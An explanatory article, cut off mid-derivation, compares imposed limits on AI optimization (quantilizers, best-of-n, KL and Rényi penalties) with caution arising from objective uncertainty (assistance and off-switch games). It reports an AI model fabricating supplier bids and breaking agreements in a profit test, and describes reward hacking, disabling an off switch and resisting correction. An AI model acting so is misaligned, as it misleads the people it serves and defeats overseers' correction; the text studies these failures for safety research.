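# Imposed limits on optimization compared with caution that follows from uncertainty about the objective

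## What are the two ways to make an AI optimize less hard?

Optimization means searching for the action that scores best on some stated measure. People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want, so the measure is nearly always a simplification. A system that searches hard enough tends to find actions that score well but cause harm the measure doesn't count. AI safety researchers have proposed two broad remedies. One limits how hard the system may search, whatever it believes about its goal. The other leaves the search unrestricted but makes the system uncertain about its goal, in the expectation that this uncertainty will lead it to act carefully.

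A shop owner might tell an AI assistant to raise sales. The owner wants the shop to make money, keep its regular customers, obey the law and still exist in five years, along with many other things that would only come to mind after something went wrong. Together these make up the true objective, which nobody can write out in full, so the assistant is given a proxy, weekly sales. For a while it improves both by keeping popular goods in stock and answering questions quickly. But it can also raise sales by selling below cost, announcing a last-chance offer every morning, or talking people into buying things they will return next week.

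How far the assistant goes in that direction depends on how it chooses. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected score, which is calculated by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A promotion with an even chance of bringing in $2,000 or nothing has an expected value of $1,000, so a maximizer prefers it to a certain $900. The rule sets no point at which sales are high enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this way of building machines the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes a passage in which Russell says that an optimizer will often push the things an objective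 omits to extreme values. In the shop, the omitted things would include the profit margin and the customers' patience.

The example is no longer hypothetical. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In one such test, described in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the instruction was to maximize the closing bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 and Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478. A later model, Claude Opus 5, raised the record to an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. No real customer lost money, but Andon Labs has since put a Claude-based agent called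 Luna in charge of an actual shop, with $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In AI research, Goodhart's law now means that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true objective once somebody optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can cause this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, announced the article in *New paper* (2018), which gives useful examples that treat height as a proxy for skill at basketball.

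- Regressional Goodhart: choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also chooses for the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Height does help in basketball, but the best player of the day stood 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high values of the proxy may occur only in circumstances quite unlike those in which people saw it work. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
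- Causal Goodhart: acting on the proxy can break its connection with the true objective, or bypass that connection altogether. A teacher who alters the recorded test scores raises the scores and adds nothing to what the pupils know.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents, with goals of their own, learn which proxy is in use and exploit it. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

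The regressional effect is the only one that Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it, but it is often fairly harmless. In their simple model, where the proxy equals the true objective plus bell-curve noise, options with a high proxy score still have a higher true value than the rest on average, although that value is lower than their score. For example, a coach who picks the tallest applicants gets better players than one who picks at random.

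That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, an upward error of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. If they are heavy-tailed, such errors are still rare but much more common. Under one textbook heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), they occur about once in 600 draws. So if an agent compared a million plans, probably none would have an error that large in the bell-curve case, but about 1,600 would in the heavy-tailed case. Those plans would crowd the top of the agent's ranking, and their high scores would be almost entirely due to error.

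### Limits that ignore the agent's beliefs

An imposed limit is a restriction that designers place on how far an agent may optimize, regardless of what the agent believes about the objective. The designers may well choose the limit because they distrust the proxy, but the agent need not share that distrust or even be able to represent it.

Taylor and colleagues describe the aim as getting an AI system to "not try so hard", and they call the research problem mild optimization. Engineers already use crude versions. They stop training a model before it fits its training data perfectly, because fitting the data too closely tends to make the model worse on new data. Makers of chess programs limit how many moves ahead their software looks so that people can enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues add that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources and ability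 to optimize harder, and that this mildness disappears as the systems improve.

An effective limit on optimization has to apply to how the agent chooses among plans, as well as to how much its goal asks for. *Mild optimization*, an undated entry from the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, shows why a modest goal is not enough, using an AI whose score is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the agent can never be entirely certain that the first car is pink. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999, so it keeps spending resources on ever smaller gains in certainty. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success is better, but that rule allows extravagant plans as well as sensible ones.

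Many proposals therefore start from a base distribution, a reference distribution over actions that represents ordinary behaviour. It could be what humans would do in the agent's place, or what an AI model would do before anyone tuned it to score well. For the shop assistant, we could watch a thousand human shopkeepers and record how often they take each action. One such proposal, the quantilizer, ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution.

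Other limits measure how far the agent has moved from the base distribution. The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write P(x) for the probability that the agent takes action x, and Q(x) for the probability of x under the base distribution. Then

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

with the sum running over all the actions. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent has made it, then average over what the agent actually does. If the agent behaves exactly like the base distribution, the divergence is zero. If it always sends a promotional email that the base distribution would send one time in a hundred, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. And if it has any chance of doing something that never happens under the base distribution, the divergence is infinite.

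A designer can use this quantity in two ways, and the phrase "hard cap" covers both. A strict cap forbids the agent from exceeding some figure, say a divergence of 5. A fixed-strength penalty subtracts a set number of points from the proxy score for each unit of divergence. The penalty is the weaker of the two, because the agent can still go far from ordinary behaviour if a large enough error in the proxy outweighs the points subtracted. Both belong in the same category because neither the cap nor the penalty per unit changes when the agent revises its beliefs about what its users want.

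### Caution that comes from the agent's beliefs

Derived caution occurs when an agent holds back because restraint scores best given its uncertainty about the true objective. The designers give the agent a range of hypotheses about what people want and let it work out that some actions are too risky, without setting a limit on how hard it optimizes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shop's assistant has a prior (its probabilities before seeing any evidence) of 60% that the owner cares only about sales and 40% that the owner also cares about keeping regular customers. A pushy email campaign would be worth +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, while doing nothing is worth 0 in both. The expected value of the campaign is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so the assistant would send the emails.

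Suppose the owner cancels a similar campaign before the assistant acts. The assistant estimates that an owner interested only in sales would do this 10% of the time, and an owner who values regulars 70% of the time. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching estimate gives 0.06 and 0.28. Rescaling these to add up to one gives about 18% and 82%. These probabilities are the posterior, the assistant's beliefs after the evidence. The planned campaign's expected value is now about −6.5, so the assistant does not run it.

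The assistant was a maximizer throughout. It held back because holding back had the higher expected value, and if the owner had praised the earlier campaign, the same calculation would have led it to act more boldly. Theoretical work on such agents often uses assistance games, models in which an AI and a human share the human's objective but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a closely related model to show that a robot's incentive to leave its own off switch working falls to zero as its uncertainty about the human's preferences disappears.

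The two approaches differ in what happens if the shop assistant becomes convinced, rightly or wrongly, that sales figures capture everything the owner wants. A rule against doing what fewer than one human shopkeeper in a thousand would do still applies, and costs the owner some profit if the assistant is right. Caution that came from uncertainty about the owner's goals disappears, which is what the owner should want if the assistant is right but could be ruinous if it is wrong. Taylor and colleagues warned early on that, under the uncertainty approach, a system that became confidently mistaken about its goal would again have the usual incentives to gather resources and resist correction.

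### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of settling for good enough is older than AI safety. Taylor and colleagues trace it to a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing", and note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested applying it to AI agents in 2014. The more precise version came from MIRI, which announced Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers in late 2015 in *New paper: “Quantilizers”*. The announcement's example of a maximizer was an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. By the following year, mild optimization was one of eight research topics that Taylor and colleagues proposed for the field. The Arbital entry lists a dozen or so alternative names for it, including "soft optimization" and "good-not-great optimization".

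Objective uncertainty came from Russell's group at Berkeley. In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the first assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and named the game after the paper's title. One of their motivating examples was a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. That August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), which Russell leads, announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 for its launch. In a January 2017 talk, Russell (2017) summarized the programme in three lines on a slide: the robot's only objective is to realize human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

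The two groups knew each other's work. Taylor and colleagues discuss the Berkeley proposal in the section after the one on mild optimization. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) lists "constraints on a smart system" and "value alignment" as separate routes to good AI systems, then describes research on value alignment.

Researchers disagree about whether the two routes are separate, that is, whether an agent that knew how unreliable its objective was would still need an imposed limit. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued that if we account properly for all our uncertainty about what we want, no Goodhart problem remains. An imposed limit would then be a stopgap for agents that model their own ignorance badly. Abram Demski disagrees in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, pointing out that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is itself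 a slightly wrong objective, and that optimizing such an objective hard is what caused the Goodhart problem in the first place. An *AISC team report* from 2023, written at the research programme AI Safety Camp, partly supports both views. It concludes that maximizing is always the best policy for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective, but that errors in those beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back.

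## What does an imposed limit guarantee, and what must be right for it to hold?

The designers of a quantilizer supply a base distribution D over actions, a proxy score U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined probability under D reaches q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it samples directly from D. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under D.

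The guarantee comes from simple arithmetic. The actions that survive the cut had a total probability of q, and their probabilities now have to add up to 1, so the agent multiplies each of them by 1/q. (An action that straddles the cut gets less.) Every other action drops to zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm, zero or greater, that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

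Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · C(a).

If a quantilizer uses the top fraction q of its base distribution, its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. As MIRI put it when announcing Jessica Taylor's paper, using the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much as the base distribution, and using the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. The designers only have to be right that ordinary behaviour incurs little hidden cost, without knowing what that cost consists of or which actions carry it.

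Suppose the shop assistant has 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 1,000 units of hidden harm (it gets the owner prosecuted, say) while the rest do none. Picking at random does 1 unit of harm on average. If the illegal plan brings in the most sales, a maximizer picks it every time and does 1,000 units of harm. A 10% quantilizer keeps 100 plans and picks each with probability 1/100, so it does 10 units of harm on average if the illegal plan is among them, and none otherwise.

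That figure of 10 is an average, though. One time in a hundred, the assistant still picks the illegal plan and the owner bears the full loss of 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 1,000 stands for.

### The best guarantee available, and when it applies

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same worst-case expected cost has a higher expected proxy score. For any rule for choosing actions, let t be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability relative to the base distribution. If the designers know only that the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is small, all of that cost could come from the action whose probability the rule raises most, and its expected cost would then be t times the base cost. For a given base cost, t alone therefore determines the worst case. Among rules that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of t, the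 quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows and gives the others none.

If a rule gives any probability to an action that the base distribution never takes, its losses have no bound. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to a human will usually settle on one action. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has a base probability of zero. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such mixtures of imitation and optimization can therefore incur unlimited losses.

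Carey also asked what happens if the proxy can err in both directions. He defines hidden reward as the true value of an action minus its proxy score, so a hidden cost is a negative hidden reward. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average hidden reward is no worse than −k for some known k. This assumes that if a teacher leaves something out of the instructions, the demonstrations must show it. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how far above and below zero the hidden reward can go.

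If hidden reward can't exceed some ceiling c, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its true value is at least

expected proxy score − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, this is Taylor's original result. The guarantee weakens quickly as the ceiling c rises. For k = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 10 when c = 0 but 55 when c = 5, because common hidden benefits can offset a much larger but rare harm in the demonstrators' average.

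If hidden reward cannot fall below −c but has no upper limit, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the demonstrators' average proxy score minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two, so there is no reason to choose a quantilizer in between.

If the hidden reward has neither a lower nor an upper bound, only pure imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy must take some action more often than they do and another less often. The first action could be terrible and the second wonderful, in proportions that cancel out in the demonstrations. The demonstrators' average reward would then look fine, but the agent would have shifted toward the terrible action and away from the wonderful one.

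The argument for a quantilizer seems about right for a narrow job such as drafting an email, since a draft can do much more unnoticed harm than unnoticed good. The argument is much harder to defend for an agent that runs a company for years, because its decisions could have very large side effects, good or bad.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of training environments. In each, he replaced the true score with a flawed proxy and compared three kinds of agent: one trained to maximize the proxy, one trained to imitate human players, and quantilizers trained to imitate only the human attempts with the highest proxy scores.

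| Task | Human attempts | Proxy | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

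The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true score in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. Larger values of q barely improved on imitation in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the maximizer but mostly not for the imitator.

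The theory didn't predict this pattern either. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where hidden reward has a ceiling, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score, so the quantilizer should have done best there. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The agent sees a sample of human play instead of the full base distribution, and it only approximates the top fraction of that sample. It also had little data to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't consistently raise even the proxy score, so those runs are better evidence of how hard it is to imitate good players than of the limit's value.

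### Picking the best of n samples

Few AI developers use anything called a quantilizer, but many use a similar method, best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. An answer can be selected only if the model writes it at least once in n tries, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of writing it in one try. Selection therefore makes no answer more than n times likelier, so the expected hidden harm rises at most n-fold. This is the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q.

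Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, if no two answers tie, best-of-n returns answer a with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than a and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the shop example, if the illegal plan has the highest proxy score, the best of 10 samples is that plan with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. The average hidden cost is then about 9.96, almost the same as the 10% quantilizer's 10.

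Best-of-n is also easy to run because it doesn't require finding where the top 10% begins. Researchers had long treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. For n = 10 the bound is about 1.4, while a 10% quantilizer's divergence can reach 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The true divergence of best-of-n can be far below the bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds about 0.69 however many samples are drawn, because the better answer can at most double in probability.

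### KL limits and catastrophic Goodhart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a different kind of imposed limit. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model is the proxy, and the language model as it was before this training is the base distribution. To keep the trained model close to the base distribution, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for the KL divergence between the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Without such safeguards, over-optimized models tend to produce nonsensical text.

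A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become. KL divergence averages over everything the model does, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far likelier. Suppose the base model produces a certain string once in a billion answers, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The string is now a million times likelier, but the divergence is only about 0.013. If the reward model mistakenly gives that string a score of one million, the average reward rises by 1,000, even though 99.9% of the model's answers are unchanged.

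*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that limiting how far a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) diverges from the base model may not limit its proxy score. The paper treats the proxy as the true value plus an error. If the proxy's scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from the error and not from the true value, some policies' proxy scores grow without bound as their divergence goes to zero, while their true value ends up no higher than the base model's.

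The proof builds such a policy directly. Pick a high score t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, and scale everything else down slightly. Since each of those outputs is worth more than t, they add roughly c or more to the average score. The divergence this costs is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / probability that the base model scores above t).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence needed for a given gain approaches zero as t rises. For example, if the base model exceeds a score t with probability 1/t³, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. The agent does better by cheating less often and getting a higher score each time. Under a bell curve, the logarithm grows like t², so the divergence needed rises with t and the agent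 can't benefit from this strategy.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that easing the penalty can make the true value as high as one likes if the error is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. So whether a KL limit works depends on how heavy the tails of the error are, which developers seldom check.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" examines how scores are distributed in two open-source reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for strings that Starling would score unusually highly.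 Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points and produce a divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could keep only the top one in 630,000 outputs.

This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is not what happens in ordinary RLHF today. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, so training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training probably would find them under a strict cap on divergence. A model already at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare cheating answers more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its normal answers slip back to the base level. They note that a bounded reward would prevent the problem, though a bound can itself be an error. If a stock-trading agent's rewards are capped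 above and below, it has no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond those limits.

Light tails don't make a proxy safe either. Researchers have seen reward models lead to worse answers when optimized hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors aren't independent of the true value. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the independence assumption and supports them on its importance. When the true value and the error both follow bell curves, and the true value varies more, pushing up the proxy still raises the true value, whatever the correlation between value and error. But the paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case where large errors tend to occur with low true value. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the true value to its minimum, below the base level that Kwa and colleagues found.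 In this example, a somewhat lighter (but still heavy) tail made the true value fall faster, so thinner tails are not always safer.

Another line of work replaces the KL divergence with one that takes rare, extreme changes more seriously. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α:

D_α(P, Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action has become more likely. A quantilizer limits this factor. In the one-in-a-billion example above, the KL divergence was 0.013, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9.

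Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a cap on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the proxy score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n has similar protection, since its proxy score grows only as a power of log n. When they deliberately made a language model's rewards heavy-tailed, the answers first improved and then got much worse under a KL penalty, but mostly improved and levelled off under a Rényi penalty. They also found a heavier upper tail under KL when they trained a model to attack a reward model with nonsense strings. This finding makes the bell curves that Kwa and colleagues measured less reassuring, because a strong optimizer is more like an attacker than a random sampler. The new guarantee limits only the proxy score and does not ensure that the true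 value goes up.

### A safe base distribution and a sensible q

All of these bounds multiply the base distribution's unmeasured harm, so they are useful only if that harm is small. Suppose that 1% of shopkeepers cheat on their taxes and spend the extra money on promotions, which puts them at the top of the sales ranking. A 10% quantilizer will then cheat 10% of the time, and a 1% quantilizer will always cheat. The bound still holds, but the designers wrongly assumed that ordinary behaviour was harmless enough for its harm to be multiplied by 100. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

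In practice the base distribution is usually a model trained to imitate people, which adds another source of error. A model trained on a finite amount of human behaviour has to assign some probability to actions that no human in the data took, and an optimizer can amplify those too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports that language models tuned under a KL limit tend to amplify the imitator's simple behaviours more than behaviours characteristic of the people it imitates. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. If the human demonstrators never attempt some action, a KL limit relative to such an imitator could stop even a superhuman planner from attempting it. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

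Choosing q is no easier, because the right value depends enormously on the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution where designers have the least data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed error. If the correlation between the proxy and the true objective is ρ, selecting a smaller top fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, one shouldn't select a smaller fraction than about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, or the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve error and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's formula allows selecting roughly the top one in 50 billion before the proxy stops being informative.

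Designers could instead tune the limit by trial. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the strength of optimization beyond which the true reward starts to fall. For best-of-n and some similar methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, which makes the threshold reasonably easy to search for. But the search requires measuring the true reward, at least on test cases, and designers who could measure it well would have much less need for a proxy.

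A limit can also be too tight. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests on robot-control models that propose 75 candidate actions, which a separate verifier scores. Always taking the top score favours actions that the verifier has overrated. Without any selection, the robot completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. A softer rule, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but softening the rule much further lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of verifier error.

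### Long tasks and repeated use

The factor of 1/q applies to one choice. An agent that makes many choices can apply the limit to each step or to the whole sequence. If a 10% quantilizer applies it to each of ten steps, each action can be ten times as likely as normal, so a particular sequence of ten actions can be 10¹⁰ times as likely, compared with only ten times if the limit applies to the whole sequence. The agent could then plausibly carry out a harmful plan that takes ten unusual steps, which no human would complete by chance.

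The alternative is to rank whole plans, or whole policies, and pick from the top fraction. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing situation. The bound of 1/q then applies to the entire sequence of actions, so all the steps must share it. If a total factor of 10 is spread evenly over 100 steps, each action can be only about 2.3% more likely than it would be for a human. Such an agent would imitate a person very closely unless it concentrated its departures from human behavior in a few important steps. Sampling enough complete human plans to find the top 10% would also be slow if each plan takes a year to carry out.

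Repeated use raises the total risk even if every decision respects the bound. Suppose a human employee has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each decision, and a 10% quantilizer has ten times that chance. Over 10,000 decisions, the human causes a disaster with probability 1% and the quantilizer with probability 9.5%. Over 100,000 decisions, which a company could reach in a day by running many copies, the probabilities rise to 9.5% and 63%. Designers therefore have to set q for the whole period of deployment. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

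A single action can also lead to many later ones. An agent told to settle for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do the work, since that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution. That depends on the habits of the people whose behavior makes up the distribution, and handing tasks to optimizing software is becoming more common every year.

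### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with a short list?

Some people doubt that a quantilizer is much different from a maximizer. They argue that it performs about as well as a perfect maximizer limited to strategies with short descriptions, so it should be about as dangerous.

Suppose a long numbered list of strategies is drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in every 1,000 belongs to the top 0.1%, so one of these will probably appear in the first few thousand entries. Identifying that entry takes roughly 10 to 12 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A maximizer limited to that many bits of output can therefore select a strategy as good as those a 0.1% quantilizer picks. Conversely, suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with shorter programs likelier. Any particular 10-bit program then has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so a quantilizer with a q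 of about 0.001 can select the best of them. A very short program might be enough to search for the plan with the highest score and carry it out.

The second half of this argument needs random programs as the base distribution, which is a very poor choice because nobody has any reason to believe that their average hidden cost is low. If the base distribution is what human shopkeepers do, 10 bits of selection only allow a choice among about 1,000 things that shopkeepers do. The objection is right that q provides no safety by itself, and its way of counting selection in bits is useful. Each extra bit halves q and doubles the hidden cost that the guarantee permits, so a task where only one human attempt in a billion succeeds needs about 30 bits, and the guarantee then permits a billion times the base distribution's average hidden cost.

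### The pressure to loosen the limit

Even a well-chosen limit works only if its operators keep it in place. If the quantilizer works as designed, loosening the limit by lowering q raises the expected proxy score or leaves it unchanged, and that score by definition excludes the hidden harm. Anyone who judges the system by its measured results will therefore see a case for loosening the limit at every review, and no case for tightening it until something goes wrong. The pressure to loosen it will be stronger at a company whose competitor has already loosened its own.

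An imposed limit may greatly reduce the performance of the most capable systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back superhuman intelligence. It offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but "no roadmap to A+ performance". A developer who wants that higher performance has to decide how much of the guarantee to give up, and a fixed limit provides no information about when doing so would be safe.

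## How does uncertainty about the objective make an AI cautious?

Uncertainty about the objective does not by itself make an AI cautious. If an agent can learn nothing more before it acts, maximizing expected value over many possible objectives produces the same behaviour as maximizing a single objective, their average.

Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the reward functions (rules for scoring plans) that might be the true objective, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the agent's probabilities for them. The expected score of a plan a is

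p₁ · R₁(a) + p₂ · R₂(a) + … = R̄(a),

where R̄ is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. An agent that wants the highest expected score therefore wants the highest R̄. It would choose the same plan if its designers had told it that R̄ was certainly correct.

In an example from the paper that introduced assistance games, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. After watching the human for a while, it believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, so its average is 1/6. On average, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in this kind of problem the robot acts as though it knew θ was exactly 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, and its remaining uncertainty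 doesn't change its choice.

Three things can turn uncertainty into caution. One is a chance to learn more, or to let a human correct the plan, before the damage is done. Another is an objective whose value falls steeply when the agent neglects something, as a diet's value does if it leaves out water. The averaging identity still holds, but the average favours balanced plans. The third is a decision rule that gives bad cases more weight than their probability, so the agent chooses a reliably mediocre plan over one that might be terrible.

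### Assistance games

Assistance games rely on learning and correction. The human and the robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ. Only the human can see θ, but both know the prior over it. In each round they observe the situation and each other's actions, so the robot can infer θ from what the human does. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

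Since both players get the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In the office-supplies example, the human first makes two items while the robot watches. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly one half.

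Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A program played the human and steered the robot for the first half of each run. It either went straight to the best spot and stayed there or took a path chosen to teach the robot about the rewards, which in the published example meant visiting both high-reward areas. The robot performed significantly better after the demonstrations designed to teach it.

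Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, though less than in most games with hidden information. Only θ is hidden, so the robot can act optimally by tracking the current situation and its beliefs about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Using an optimal pair of strategies still assumes that the two players agreed on them beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human to follow their part.

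The robot's caution also lasts only while it can still learn. Once the human has finished teaching and the robot works alone, the averaging identity applies again, and this is when the office-supplies robot makes its 90 staples.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a much smaller model to isolate the value of correction. A robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, for example by disabling its off switch, for a value of U. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or press the switch.

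A rational human approves the plan if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

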